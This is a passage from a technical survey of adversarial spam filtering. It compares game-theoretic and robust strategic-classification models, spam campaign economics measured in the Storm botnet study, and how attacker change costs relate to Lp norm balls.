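Brückner, Kanzow and Scheffer (2012), in *Static Prediction Games for Adversarial Learning Problems*, considered it too pessimistic to assume that the spammer sees the filter before he moves, because email providers don't publish their filters. In their game, both sides move at once. The learner chooses the filter's weights, and a single player representing all senders, honest and dishonest, chooses how to alter the messages. Each player wants to minimise the sum of a penalty and a loss that depends on the filter's scores. The learner is penalised for extreme weights and the senders for moving messages far from the originals.

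Brückner and colleagues listed four conditions under which it is rational to play a Nash equilibrium in this game: the players move simultaneously, each knows the other's costs and possible moves, each minimises their own costs, and there is only one equilibrium. If there are several equilibria, the players may pick different ones, and the resulting combination can be arbitrarily bad for both.

They proved that at least one equilibrium exists if:

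- each player's loss is a smooth, convex function of the filter's score;
- each penalty is smooth and strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards everywhere, as a squared distance does;
- each player's possible moves form a closed, bounded and convex set.

Uniqueness of the equilibrium needs further conditions on the losses, the penalties and the weight each player gives to individual messages. An earlier proof by Brückner and Scheffer was wrong. Kanzow noticed that it showed two parts of a matrix were each stable in the required sense, then assumed that their sum was too.

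The 2004 game meets none of the three existence conditions. Each word is either present or absent, so the set of possible messages isn't convex. The spammer gains nothing from a lower spam score unless the label changes. He also pays a fixed price for each change, whereas with a squared-distance cost the first small change costs almost nothing. Brückner and colleagues' senders therefore have a reason to alter a message slightly even when it can't pass the filter, while the 2004 spammer leaves such a message unchanged.

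Dritsoula and colleagues studied a game in which the attacker keeps his reward even when the defender detects him, and found equilibria in which the defender has to choose at random what to flag. Suppose three kinds of attack bring rewards of 4, 5 and 7, and the penalty for detection is 10. If the defender always flagged the two most rewarding kinds, the attacker would switch to the third, and she would flag innocent users without catching him. She can instead flag nothing 70% of the time, only the attack worth 7 in 20% of cases, and the attacks worth 5 and 7 in the remaining 10%. The attack worth 5 then brings 5 − 0.1 × 10 = 4, and the attack worth 7 brings 7 − 0.3 × 10 = 4. The attack worth 4 is never flagged, so all three bring the same payoff and he has no reason to prefer any of them.

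The attacker also has to keep the defender indifferent. Suppose a quarter of users are attackers, she loses 10 for each false alarm, and normal users produce the same three patterns 80%, 10% and 10% of the time. In equilibrium, the attacker uses them 40%, 30% and 30% of the time. She sometimes flags the last two, and he uses them equally often because normal users do. If he used either one more often, she would always flag it.

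Since this game is equivalent to a zero-sum game, the defender could publish her probabilities without losing anything, as long as the attacker couldn't see which rule she had drawn for his case.

| Model | Order of moves | Attacker's payoff | Defender's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardt and colleagues | classifier first | 1 or −1 for the decision, minus the cost of the change | share of correct decisions |
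| Brückner and colleagues | simultaneous | depends smoothly on the score, minus a penalty for moving messages | depends smoothly on the score, minus a penalty for extreme weights |
| Dritsoula and colleagues | simultaneous | reward for the attack, minus a fixed penalty if detected | the attacker's payoff with its sign reversed, minus the cost of false alarms |

Dritsoula and colleagues acknowledged that their model doesn't fit a filter that hides blocked spam from users, because those messages earn the spammer nothing. They thought the model fitted fake news better, since a false story can earn money before anyone removes it.

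Which order of play fits spam depends on how fast the spammer learns compared with how fast the filter changes. If he can run thousands of test queries against a filter that stays in place for weeks, the filter has in effect moved first. Brückner and colleagues suggested that repeated simultaneous games are a better description when the learner keeps adding new attacks to the training data.

### When the designer can only guess at the spammer's costs

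All these models let the designer know the spammer's payoffs exactly. Naveiro and colleagues replaced this knowledge with probabilities. Their approach, adversarial risk analysis, advises one player and treats the other's decision as uncertain. The designer writes down probability distributions for what the spammer wants and believes, then simulates his choice:

1. She draws a gain, a penalty for getting caught, a price per added word and an appetite for risk.
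2. For each possible disguise, she draws the spammer's belief about the chance that the filter will block it.
3. She works out which disguise, if any, would give this imaginary spammer the highest expected utility.
4. She repeats this many times. The share of runs in which message x becomes x′ is her estimate of the probability that the real spammer would make that change.

The filter then blocks x′ if

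Σ P(x becomes x′) · P(x | +) > [U(−,−) − U(+,−)] P(−) P(x′ | −) / ([U(+,+) − U(−,+)] P(+))

The sum runs over every message that could have become x′, including x′ itself. If the designer knew everything about the spammer, each P(x becomes x′) would be 0 or 1, and the sum would equal the 2004 filter's corrected spam probability.

In the eight-version example, that filter passed the original message x and the version with changes a and c that a careless spammer would send. Suppose the designer thinks the spammer has a 70% chance of disguising x with c alone, a 20% chance of using both a and c, and a 10% chance of changing nothing. The spam probability of x is then 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001, twice its probability among legitimate mail. For the version with a and c, the spam probability is 0.2 × 0.01 from disguising x, plus the version's original 0.0002. The total is 0.0022, compared with 0.002 among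 legitimate mail. The filter now blocks both of these and the version with c alone.

The hardest part is the spammer's belief about the filter. That belief depends on what he thinks the designer expects him to do, which depends on what she thinks he believes, and so on. Naveiro and colleagues stopped at the first level. They centred the spammer's belief on the filter's probability that the message was spam and added an adjustable amount of uncertainty.

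The experiment used 4,601 emails, of which 1,813 were spam, and 54 yes-or-no word features. In each of 100 runs, the filter trained on a different three quarters of the emails and was tested on the rest. The simulated spammer could add one word to each message and knew the exact probability that the filter would block each version.

With equal penalties for both kinds of mistake and little uncertainty about the spammer's beliefs, the filter labelled 91.9% of the emails correctly, compared with 76.1% for naive Bayes. The filter missed 17.7% of the spam and blocked 1.9% of the legitimate mail. Naive Bayes missed 50.0% of the spam. The published table lists its rate of blocked legitimate mail as 68.0%, but only 6.8% is consistent with its accuracy, so the decimal point is probably misplaced.

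When the spammer could add two words, naive Bayes missed 60.1% of the spam in this collection and all of it in Enron-Spam and Ling-Spam. A faster version of the new filter, which used a sample half the size of the full set of possible original messages, missed 18.7% in this collection, 30.5% in Enron-Spam and 5.7% in Ling-Spam.

These results favour the filter, because the simulated spammer's gain, costs and risk tolerance were exactly at the centre of the distributions the filter assumed. Naveiro and colleagues therefore also tested it against spammers whose beliefs about being blocked differed from the assumed ones. They compared it with a game-theoretic filter that treated the assumed beliefs as certain.

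When the spammer's beliefs were close to the assumed ones, the two filters did about equally well, and allowing for too much uncertainty made the new filter worse. When his beliefs were further off, the new filter did better. Its accuracy stayed above 89% when the errors followed the kind of distribution it was designed for, and above 87% when they followed another kind. These tests changed only the spammer's beliefs, so they don't show what happens if the designer is badly wrong about the spammer's gain or prices, or about how many words he will add.

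### How a small error in the cost can ruin a filter

If a designer has no good basis for a probability distribution and picks one plausible cost function instead, a small error in that function can do a great deal of harm, as Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld (2023) showed in *One-Shot Strategic Classification Under Unknown Costs*. They considered a designer who must commit to one linear classifier and can't revise it after seeing how people respond. As in Hardt and colleagues' game, both good and bad candidates may alter their features.

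Their costs increase with a measure of distance. They called the L2 norm by far the most common choice in this literature. *Beyond Rational Illusion* (2026) describes the usual choice as the Mahalanobis distance, a version of L2 that weights the features and allows for correlations between them.

For a linear classifier, the cost function matters only because it determines a candidate's reach, the most he can raise his score before the cost exceeds his gain. If each feature has a fixed price per unit, his reach is his budget times the highest ratio of weight to price. The spammer's search rule in the 2004 paper used the same ratio to identify hopeless messages. For costs based on other distances, a quantity called the dual norm replaces this ratio.

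To illustrate their construction with numbers, suppose a higher score means a sender is more likely to be legitimate. Every legitimate sender starts at 0.005 and every spammer at −0.005, and the designer believes everyone can raise his score by up to 1.00. If so, legitimate senders can reach 1.005 and spammers only 0.995, so a threshold of 1.00 separates them perfectly.

If the designer assumes that everyone's reach is 1.00 but it is actually 1.02, the spammers get to 1.015 and all of them pass. If she assumes 1.02, she sets the threshold at 1.02. If the true reach is then 1.00, legitimate senders get only to 1.005 and the filter blocks them all. With equal numbers of spammers and legitimate senders, a 2% error in the assumed reach cuts accuracy from 100% to 50%.

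Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld proved that such a case exists for any two different cost matrices, the tables of numbers that set the relative prices of changing each feature. If a share ε of the senders is legitimate, the error is ε when the designer overestimates the reach and 1 − ε when she underestimates it. (Their theorem as printed names the same cost twice in its last clause, but the proof makes the intended meaning clear.)

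The construction depends on legitimate senders also altering their messages. If only spammers did so, as in the 2004 game, a threshold that stopped spammers with the longer reach would also stop those with the shorter one. Overestimating the reach would then be the cautious choice, though it would block more legitimate mail near the threshold. When legitimate senders must also alter their messages to pass, overestimating the reach can leave them unable to pass.

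The example also places the two groups extremely close together. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld went on to a more ordinary case, in which each group's features follow a bell curve. Suppose the centres lie 2 standard deviations on either side of the midpoint. Their formula then gives these accuracies:

| Error in the assumed reach, in standard deviations | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0 | 97.7% |
| 0.1 | 97.7% |
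| 0.5 | 96.3% |
| 1 | 92.0% |
| 2 | 75.0% |
| 3 | 57.9% |

Here a small error in the reach does almost no harm, but a small error in a feature's cost can cause a large error in the reach if the feature costs little to change. A spammer with a budget of 1 can move a feature by 50 units if each unit costs 0.02, and by 100 units if it costs 0.01. With many features, such errors can add up. In Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld's examples, the extra error rose towards 50% as the number of features grew.

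### Preparing for the worst plausible cost

Their remedy is to choose a whole set of plausible costs, for example a lower and an upper limit for each feature's price, and find the classifier whose worst result over the set is best:

min over classifiers of [max over plausible costs of the expected loss]

For a given classifier, only the reach matters, so the inner search needs to cover just the range from the shortest to the longest plausible reach. The worst reach may lie anywhere in this range, because a longer reach helps legitimate senders as well as spammers.

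The outer search is harder because the loss can have many local minima. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld added a penalty proportional to the classifier's reach, which discourages large weights on features that cost the spammer little to change. They proved that a modest penalty makes the problem convex, so standard methods approach the best solution to the penalised problem.

The guarantee covers every cost in the set but none outside it, and widening the set generally weakens it. In the example above, if the designer considers reaches of both 1.00 and 1.02 plausible, every threshold has a worst-case error of 50%, so she would do as well by blocking everything. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld's work is entirely theoretical, so it doesn't show how much this caution reduces accuracy on real data.

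The minimax method needs less information than adversarial risk analysis, since the designer only has to say which costs are possible, not how likely each one is. But it may sacrifice accuracy to guard against a cost that she considers very unlikely.

### Costs that change because of the filter

Even a correct estimate of the spammer's costs can go out of date, because the classifier itself can change them. *Robust Strategic Classification under Decision-Dependent Cost Uncertainty* (Alhanouti, Bayraksan and Naghizadeh, 2026) gives the example of American colleges that made admission tests optional during the COVID-19 pandemic. Demand and prices for test preparation fell, and spending moved to essay coaching and extracurricular activities. The colleges' decisions in one year changed what it cost applicants to improve each part of an application in the next.

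Alhanouti and colleagues describe a 2025 model by Sommer and colleagues in which a classifier affects demand for services that alter people's features, and so the current price of those services. In Alhanouti and colleagues' own model, the classifier's effect on costs comes later and is uncertain. The designer knows today's costs when she chooses her first classifier, and that choice determines a set of possible costs for the next group of applicants. She learns the actual costs before choosing her second classifier, but she must plan for the worst costs in that set when choosing the first.

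In experiments on synthetic data and on data partly based on college admissions, this designer accepted somewhat worse results in the first round to get better ones in the second. She had a lower total loss than a designer who ignored the effect on future costs. The improvement came partly from preparing for uncertainty and partly from choosing a first classifier that made later gaming more expensive.

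The method requires the designer to know today's costs exactly, an assumption that Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld had dropped. It also requires future costs to follow one of a limited range of formulas. Alhanouti and colleagues acknowledged that real costs may not fit any of these formulas, and that the designer would then have to use an approximation.

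## What do these cost functions capture of the costs real attackers face?

Dalvi and colleagues chose the numbers for their simulated spammer themselves, giving him a gain of 20 for each message that passed the filter and a cost of 1 for most word changes. Researchers have since measured what real spam campaigns earn and some of what they cost, but there is much less evidence about what a spammer loses by changing a word.

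### Lost sales as a change cost

A new wording costs a spammer the labor of writing it and any sales it loses compared with the old one. Lowd and Meek had the second cost in mind when they measured every message against the spammer's best sales pitch. They pointed out that a credit card fraudster similarly steals less when he skips some purchases to avoid attention.

The 2004 model has no separate term for lost sales, but they fit into the change cost. Let s(x) be what the spammer expects to earn from message x if it arrives, and let e(x, x′) be the cost of the work of turning x into x′. If he earns nothing from a blocked message, we can set

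U_A(−,+) = s(x)

W(x, x′) = s(x) − s(x′) + e(x, x′)

A disguised message that gets past the filter leaves the spammer with U_A(−,+) − W(x, x′) = s(x′) − e(x, x′), where s(x′) is what the disguised message earns and e(x, x′) is the cost of the work. If the original would earn 20, the disguised version earns 14 and the work costs 1, the change cost W(x, x′) is 6 + 1 = 7 and he keeps 20 − 7 = 13.

This works only if he knows that the disguise will pass. A blocked message sells nothing, so weakening its pitch loses him no sales, but the model subtracts the full W whether or not the message passes. If the disguise in the example has an even chance of passing, his expected payoff is really 0.5 × 14 − 1 = 6, while the model gives 0.5 × 20 − 7 = 3. A spammer who is unsure about the filter should therefore be more willing to weaken his pitch than the model implies.

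On this reading, each word change in the 2004 experiments costs the spammer 5% of what the message would have earned. That is probably too much for changing a padding word that the recipient hardly notices, and far too little for changing the product's name.

### What a message earns

The best measurements of spam earnings come from *Spamalytics* (2008), for which Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues infiltrated Storm, a botnet, or network of infected computers that criminals control remotely. Storm's "worker" machines sent the spam and received their instructions through other infected machines that acted as relays. The researchers ran eight relays of their own and changed the web links in the instructions that passed through them, so recipients who clicked reached harmless copies of the spammers' sites.

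One campaign advertised an online pharmacy. Visitors to the researchers' copy of the site could fill a shopping cart but got an error page when they tried to pay, and the researchers counted each attempt as a sale. Two other campaigns, one timed for April Fools' Day, tried to trick people into installing Storm by claiming they needed it to view an electronic postcard. The copy of that site offered a harmless program that reported when someone ran it.

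| Stage | Pharmacy | Postcard | April Fool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages addressed | 347.6 million | 83.7 million | 40.1 million |
| Accepted by a mail server (estimate) | 82.7 million | 21.1 million | 10.1 million |
| Visits to the site | 10,522 | 3,827 | 2,721 |
| Purchases attempted or programs run | 28 | 316 | 225 |

The pharmacy's 28 sales in 26 days would have brought in $2,731.88, or $7.86 per million messages. The seller would probably have kept about half, because pharmacies usually paid spammers a commission of 40–50%. The researchers estimated that their relays handled about 1.5% of Storm's spam, so the whole pharmacy campaign would have brought in about $7,000 a day.

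They warned against applying these rates to other campaigns. Even for this campaign, chance alone makes the result imprecise, because a count of 28 is compatible with a true average between about 19 and 40. They also couldn't tell whether the visitors' credit cards would have worked.

The average is at least consistent with a later estimate for the whole industry. Rao and Reiley (2012) estimate in *The Economics of Spam* that spammers and the merchants they advertise gross about $200 million a year worldwide. Kanich and colleagues quoted an estimate of over 120 billion spam messages a day, which would mean revenue of at most about $4.60 per million messages. The two results aren't independent, since Rao and Reiley relied on studies in which researchers infiltrated spammers' operations.

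Rao and Reiley also estimated that spam cost American firms and consumers almost $20 billion a year, about 100 times what spammers and merchants took in. The 2004 game can represent this imbalance because it isn't zero-sum.

### From revenue to the gain

The gain in the 2004 model is what the spammer earns from a message that gets past the filter, so we need to know how many of the 347.6 million messages reached an inbox. Kanich and colleagues couldn't measure this directly, so they had Storm send the same spam to test accounts.

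| Filter | Pharmacy messages reaching the inbox, per million sent |
|---|---|
| Hotmail | 0 |
| Yahoo | 17 |
| Gmail | 68 |
| Barracuda, a filtering appliance at the researchers' department | 1,310 |

Gmail's rate can't be typical of all recipients, because only about 24,000 messages would then have reached an inbox, and 44% of them would have had to produce a visit. At the Barracuda rate, about 455,000 messages would have reached an inbox and 2.3% would have produced a visit, which is more believable. The seller's half of the revenue then comes to 0.3 cents per message that reached an inbox. If a gain of 20 represents 0.3 cents, adding one word in the 2004 experiments cost the spammer 0.015 cents.

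The gain varied widely between campaigns. About 8% of visitors to the postcard sites ran the program, while only 0.27% of visitors to the pharmacy tried to buy anything. A 2003 newspaper investigation cited by Kanich and colleagues found that one spammer made sales on 0.036% of ten million messages for a herbal stimulant, more than 4,000 times the rate of Storm's pharmacy campaign. A single value for the gain therefore can't describe a mixed stream of spam, though it may be adequate for one product.

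The postcard campaigns also had a payoff other than money, since each successful infection gave Storm another computer that could send pharmacy spam. Kanich and colleagues estimated that these campaigns could produce between 3,500 and 8,500 new bots a day. The 2004 model treats the payoff from each message as separate, so it cannot represent a message whose main benefit to the spammer is the ability to send more messages.

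The test accounts raise a different problem. The spammer in the model faces one filter, which either passes a message or blocks it, while Storm sent the same campaign to many filters at once. If version A of a message costs 4 to produce and passes the filters of 60% of recipients, and version B costs 9 and passes all of them, the better choice depends on the gain:

| Gain per message that passes | Expected profit from A | Expected profit from B |
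|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.6 × 10 − 4 = 2 | 10 − 9 = 1 |
| 20 | 0.6 × 20 − 4 = 8 | 20 − 9 = 11 |

With one filter, the gain only determines whether a disguise is worth sending, but with several, a higher gain can also justify a more expensive disguise. Adding the share of recipients he reaches to the spammer's payoff is easy, but FindMCC would then no longer solve his problem, because it finds the lowest-cost way past a single threshold.

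### Sending costs and the break-even point

Kanich and colleagues found advertisements offering to send spam to American addresses for between $70 and just over $100 per million messages, with discounts for large orders. Other reports put the price a little under $80. According to notes for a computer security course on MIT OpenCourseWare, the price is $60, and spammers who run their own botnets pay far less.

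At $80 per million messages, sending the pharmacy spam would have cost about $27,800, and the seller's half of the revenue would have been about $1,370. The price of sending would have had to be about 20 times lower for him to break even. Kanich and colleagues therefore suspected that Storm's operators were advertising the pharmacy for themselves. The pharmacy's address lists had almost the same mix of email providers as the lists used to spread Storm, and both included addresses taken from infected computers. If the operators were advertising for themselves, their main expense would have been the labour of maintaining the botnet, which the researchers guessed took two or three good programmers.

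We can combine the price of sending with the cost of a disguise. Let r be the share of messages that reach an inbox, g what the seller earns from each of those before any disguise, and ℓ the share of sales that the disguise loses. If sending a million messages costs d dollars, he breaks even when

1,000,000 × r × g × (1 − ℓ) = d

With g at 0.3 cents, he needs these shares of his messages to reach an inbox:

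| Price of sending a million messages | No sales lost | 25% of sales lost | 50% of sales lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| $80 | 2.67% | 3.56% | 5.33% |
| $60 | 2.00% | 2.67% | 4.00% |
| $4 | 0.13% | 0.18% | 0.27% |
| $1 | 0.03% | 0.04% | 0.07% |

At the Barracuda rate of 0.131%, a seller who pays $4 per million messages almost exactly breaks even. A disguise that loses half his sales is worth using only if it more than doubles the share of messages that get through. To break even, a seller who pays $80 per million needs a disguise that gets about 20 times as many messages into inboxes, even if it loses no sales.

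This supports the model's assumption that spammers give up when evasion doesn't pay. On these figures, anyone who had to hire a sender would have lost money on the pharmacy campaign, and the people who ran it probably didn't hire one. Kanich and colleagues concluded that margins might be thin enough for new defences to hurt. But the evidence is about whole campaigns and the price of sending, and it doesn't show that spammers weigh the cost of changing individual words.

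### Why these costs never appear in W

The price of sending a message doesn't depend on what it says, so it reduces the payoff from the original and the disguised version equally. It therefore cancels out of the gain, which is the difference in payoff between passing the filter and getting caught. It affects whether the spammer should send anything, but not which disguise is cheapest.

The spammer in the 2004 model can't choose to send nothing, so he sends the original message even when every disguise costs too much. If sending had a price, he would do better not to send the message in that case.

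The adapted filter would also change if spammers stopped sending messages that are too expensive to disguise. It keeps blocking these messages because it is built on the assumption that spammers send them anyway. If they stopped, any such message would have to be legitimate, and the best response would be to let it through. The filter would then also let through undisguised spam of this kind if someone sent it by mistake.

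Getting caught can also impose a cost on the spammer, because many mail providers refuse messages from computers on a blacklist of known spam sources. During the Storm study, 81% of the workers that reported on their deliveries appeared on one such blacklist, the Composite Blocking List. Most of these were listed before the researchers saw them receive any instructions, and half of the rest were added within an hour and a half.

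The general form of the 2004 model allows a negative utility for caught spam, so it can represent some of the costs of getting caught. Suppose a message earns 10 when it passes the filter and costs 4 when it is caught, so that getting it through is worth 14. Under the model's rule, the spammer would pay 12 to disguise a message that would otherwise be caught, because he would lose 2 instead of 4. A real spammer would send nothing and lose nothing. To give him that option, the model would also have to require that the disguised message bring in more than it costs.

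A fixed penalty per caught message still describes blacklisting poorly, because a listing affects everything the computer sends afterwards. Blacklists also block the sender's address, so the spammer can't avoid them by changing his wording. In the pharmacy campaign, three quarters of the messages never reached a mail server that would accept them, because the recipient's address was invalid or the server refused the sender, and different wording would not have changed this.

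MIT's lecture notes *The economics of spam* list three ways around such blocks, all of which cost the spammer something: large botnets with many addresses, stolen webmail accounts at providers too big to blacklist, and hijacked blocks of internet addresses. According to the notes, charging for every email might greatly reduce spam, even if spammers controlled other people's computers. A charge of a thousandth of a cent per message would come to $10 per million messages, more than the $7.86 the pharmacy would take in from them at Storm's rates.

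Other costs fall on the campaign as a whole. The seller needs domain names, a web host that ignores complaints and a bank that will process card payments. He also has to keep the site running after the messages go out, because about 10% of visits to the pharmacy came between a week and a month later. Like the cost of test queries, he pays these costs once and spreads them over the campaign. They determine how many messages he must send to make a profit, but not how he should word them.

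A defender who can raise one of these costs may stop a campaign without making messages more expensive to disguise. The 2004 model can't be used to compare that option with a better filter, because its defender can choose only which features to measure and how to label messages.

### When the price of two changes is not the sum of their prices

The model adds up the costs of separate changes. The sales lost by making several changes often don't equal the sum of the losses from each, because different words can tell the reader the same thing. If a mortgage advertisement contains both "mortgage" and "refinance", deleting either one may hardly matter, but deleting both leaves the reader unable to tell what is for sale. Say the message earns 10 with both words, 9.5 with one and 1 with neither. Deleting either word alone costs 0.5, so the model calculates a cost of 1 for deleting both, when the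 actual cost is 9.

The error goes the other way when the spammer replaces one word with another. Take an advertisement that contains "cheap" but not "inexpensive", and suppose the changes have these true costs:

| Change | True cost | Cost if prices add up |
|---|---|---|
| delete "cheap" | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| add "inexpensive" | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| replace "cheap" with "inexpensive" | 0.5 | 3.2 |

Li and Vorobeychik call this kind of replacement feature cross-substitution. A filter that assigns it the wrong cost will defend against the wrong change to the message. Suppose removing "cheap" is enough to get the message past the filter, "inexpensive" counts neither for nor against it, and the spammer could also get through by padding the message at a cost of 1.0. If the cost of replacing a word were the cost of removing it plus the cost of adding the new one, he should pad. In fact the replacement costs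 0.5, so he replaces the word. The adapted filter raises the spam probability of the padded version and lets through the message he actually sends.

Substitution also gives the spammer a reason to change features the filter doesn't measure, which he never does in the original model. He may add "inexpensive" even if the filter ignores it, because it wins back the sales he lost by deleting "cheap". A designer who drops a rare synonym to keep her filter small may let the spammer use it in place of a word she kept, with little loss of sales.

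Correcting the cost isn't enough to repair the adapted filter, because its search for original messages assumes that the spammer made only the changes he needed to get past the filter. If the disguised message would still pass without "inexpensive", the filter treats the word as part of the original. But the spammer had a good reason to add it, because it makes the message sell better.

One solution is to treat "cheap" and "inexpensive" as a single feature with four values: neither word, only the first, only the second, or both. The designer can then set a separate cost for each change between values, and swapping one word for the other counts as one change instead of two. The same method handles "mortgage" and "refinance". FindMCC still works, because it already allows features with many values and only requires costs to add up across different features. The filter's tests also require the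 costs within each combined feature to obey the triangle inequality.

The drawback is that a group of k words has 2ᵏ values. With ten interchangeable words, the designer would have to set a cost for every change between 1,024 values. The designer also has to know in advance which words can replace each other.

The 2004 synonym experiment used a simpler form of this idea, with one feature for each word position. That covers replacing one word with another, but not rewriting a whole sentence.

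### Different prices for adding and deleting

Huang and colleagues saw two tricks in real spam, disguising suspicious content and adding innocent content, which reduce sales in different ways. Disguising or deleting a suspicious word changes the sales pitch itself. Added words mostly distract from the pitch, and the spammer can put them where few people will look.

In the 2004 model, the cost Wᵢ(xᵢ, x′ᵢ) can be different for adding a word and for deleting it. In the two experiments where the spammer could only add words, deletion effectively had infinite cost.

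Lowd and Meek's linear cost is more restrictive when features are counts. If the ideal message contains "free" three times, using it five times costs exactly as much as using it once, because both are two steps away. Separate prices for increases and decreases would solve this:

a(x) = Σᵢ [aᵢ⁺ · max(0, xᵢ − xᵢᵃ) + aᵢ⁻ · max(0, xᵢᵃ − xᵢ)]

Here aᵢ⁺ is the cost of adding one use of word i, and aᵢ⁻ is the cost of removing one. If aᵢ⁺ is 0.1 and aᵢ⁻ is 2 for the word "free", adding two uses costs 0.2 and removing two costs 4. If features record only whether a word is present and there is only one ideal message, each word can change in only one direction, so one cost per word is enough.

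### Do spammers find the best disguise?

The 2004 model assumes that the spammer finds the best disguise. The Storm botnet shows some reasons why a real spammer may not. Its operators wrote templates with gaps, and each worker bot filled the gaps with random choices from lists of subject lines and other text, so each recipient got a slightly different message.

Random variation of this kind helps against filters that detect copies of known spam, but it isn't a search for the words that most reduce a message's score. The spammer in the 2004 model has no reason to vary his messages, because the filter classifies each one separately, without comparing it to earlier messages. Against a filter that does compare them, the lowest-cost disguise becomes less useful each time he sends it. Assigning a cost to each change can't capture this, because the cost also depends on how many similar messages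 he has already sent.

Storm's operators also had poor information about filters. Workers reported whether a mail server had accepted each message, but a server can accept a message and then put it in the junk folder, as Gmail did with much of Storm's spam. The operators couldn't tell from these reports which wording reached the inbox, though they could have learned more by opening test accounts, as Lowd and Meek's spammer does.

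Hotmail shows more clearly how the spammers responded to failure. It was the most common provider on Storm's lists, with 8.5% of all addresses, and Storm kept sending to it even though none of the spam sent to the test accounts there reached an inbox. This fits the 2004 model, which treats sending as free, as it nearly was for people who already controlled a botnet.

A designer can allow for spammers who play imperfectly by giving undisguised spam a positive probability, as Naveiro and colleagues' filter does. In the example with eight versions of one message, the original was 20 times as common in spam as in legitimate mail, so the filter blocks it once the designer assumes that more than 5% of spammers change nothing. The filter still blocks the expected disguise too, so in this case the designer can remove the worst error without introducing another by slightly doubting the spammer's skill.

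### Prices that change over time

The model's costs are fixed, but defences and technology have changed the real ones. Kanich and colleagues described how blacklists led spammers to send through other people's computers, and how filters that analyse text led them to build programs that vary it. These programs replaced a cost per message with a cost per campaign, because once a spammer has one, producing another variation takes almost no labour.

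Language models, programs trained to produce text, could go further and rewrite a whole message instead of filling gaps in a template. Whether rewriting it for every recipient would pay depends on how much each message earns. Suppose each rewrite costs 0.002 cents, or $20 per million messages. The seller in the pharmacy campaign earned only $3.93 per million, so he would profit from rewriting each message only if it raised the share reaching an inbox from 0.13% to more than 0.8%. This assumes that the new versions sell as well as the old one.

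A spammer who rewrites a template once and sends it to a million people pays almost nothing per message for the rewriting, whoever does it. For a fraudster who hopes to steal $2,000 from one victim, even writing a separate message for each target is a negligible expense. Cheap rewriting should therefore matter most for fraud aimed at individuals, where the labour of writing used to be a larger obstacle.

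Automatic rewriting reduces e(x, x′), the cost of the work. It may also reduce lost sales, if the program finds wordings that sell equally well. Both effects lower the change cost and enlarge the reachable set, the versions of a message that the spammer can afford. A filter built on the old costs would then miss disguises that have become affordable. Features that the sale depends on, such as a working link or phone number, remain expensive to change. Hardt and colleagues also treated these as costly to remove.

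The table compares the costs in this section with the 2004 model.

| Real cost or condition | Status in the model | Reason or necessary change |
|---|---|---|
| Lost sales from one change | represented | part of W, if the spammer knows whether the message will pass |
| Work of changing one message | represented | part of W |
| Different prices for adding and deleting | represented | Wᵢ can depend on the direction of the change |
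| Words that can replace each other | can be extended | treat each group of words as one feature |
| Earnings that differ between messages | can be extended | let the gain depend on the message |
| Several filters with different rules | can be extended | count the share of recipients each version reaches; FindMCC no longer applies |
| Price of sending a message | can be extended | let the spammer send nothing |
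| Spammers who don't play optimally | can be extended | give undisguised or badly disguised spam a positive probability |
| Blacklisting of the sender | mostly omitted | a penalty for caught spam covers one message, not the later ones |
| Domains, web hosting and payment processing | omitted | the campaign pays these whatever its messages say |
| Test queries | omitted | the spammer already knows the filter |
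| Loss of effect when many messages are alike | omitted | the filter judges each message separately |
| Prices that change with defences or technology | omitted | W stays fixed, so the designer has to estimate it again |

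## Is an Lp norm ball a special case of the cost model?

A spammer's costs are hard to measure, and most later research on altered inputs leaves them out. Kireev and colleagues recount that early work gave the attacker a cost to minimise, and that researchers largely replaced costs with distance limits after discovering adversarial examples in image classifiers. Under such a limit, the attacker can make any change inside a norm ball at no cost.

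An Lp norm ball is a special case of the cost model in the sense that every norm ball corresponds to some change cost. But a filter designed to withstand all changes within the ball is the best filter for the spam game only if several further conditions hold.

### From a price to a radius

Suppose a change costs the spammer k for every unit of Lp distance:

W(x, x′) = k · ‖x − x′‖ₚ

He sends a disguise only if it costs less than his gain, g. His reachable set therefore contains every version with

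‖x − x′‖ₚ < g / k

This set is a norm ball whose radius, epsilon, is the gain divided by the price per unit of change. With a gain of 10 and a price of 2, epsilon is 5.

In the earlier example, the spammer would gain 10 by changing a message's word counts from (5, 2, 0) to (2, 2, 4). The L-infinity distance is 4, so the change costs 8 and he makes it. The L1 distance is 7, so the change costs 14 and he doesn't. The L2 distance is 5, so the cost equals his gain, and under the 2004 rule he changes nothing. The ball is therefore open, meaning that it excludes the points at distance exactly epsilon, which norm-ball research usually includes. Excluding them hardly matters for features that vary continuously, but for word counts it can reduce the largest allowed change by a whole word.

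A 0–infinity cost gives the closed ball directly:

W(x, x′) = 0 if ‖x − x′‖ₚ ≤ ε, and infinity otherwise

Any positive, finite gain now leads to the same reachable set. The trick is not limited to balls. *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (Sundaram, Vullikanti and colleagues, 2020) points out that any list of permitted changes becomes a cost function if permitted changes are free and all others cost infinity, though its printed formula swaps the two values. For example, a spammer who may add any of twelve particular words and do nothing else also has a 0–infinity cost.

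The 2004 paper restricts costs further by requiring the total to be a sum of per-feature costs. All four common Lp balls still fit the cost model, but in different ways.

| Ball | Cost of changing one feature | Does the triangle inequality hold? |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | a fixed price for any change | yes |
| L1 | a price for each unit of change | yes |
| L2 | a price times the square of the change | no |
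| L-infinity | nothing up to ε, infinity beyond it | no |

For L2, the spammer can afford changes whose squares add up to less than g / k, so the radius is the square root of g / k. Squared costs break the triangle inequality because a change of 2 units costs twice as much in one step as in two steps of 1 unit. L-infinity also breaks it, because two free steps can lead to a point that a single step can't reach. The adapted filter's shortcut for finding original messages relies on this inequality, so it has no guarantee against spammers with either kind of cost.

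The problem disappears for yes-or-no features, which have no intermediate values. But an L-infinity ball is then useless because every change has a size of 1, so the ball contains either only the original message or every possible message.

### The budgets in the 2004 experiments

The simulated spammer of 2004 already had a budget of this kind. When he could add up to 19 words but not delete any, the messages he could reach formed one side of an L0 ball, also called a Hamming ball.

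When the spammer paid 0.1 for each character he added, the ball was weighted by word length. Dalvi and colleagues gave the limit as 200 added characters, but it is really 199, because the additions must cost less than his gain of 20. He could add 39 five-letter words or 19 ten-letter words. In the synonym experiment, he could reach only the messages in a Hamming ball that took at most 19 synonym swaps.

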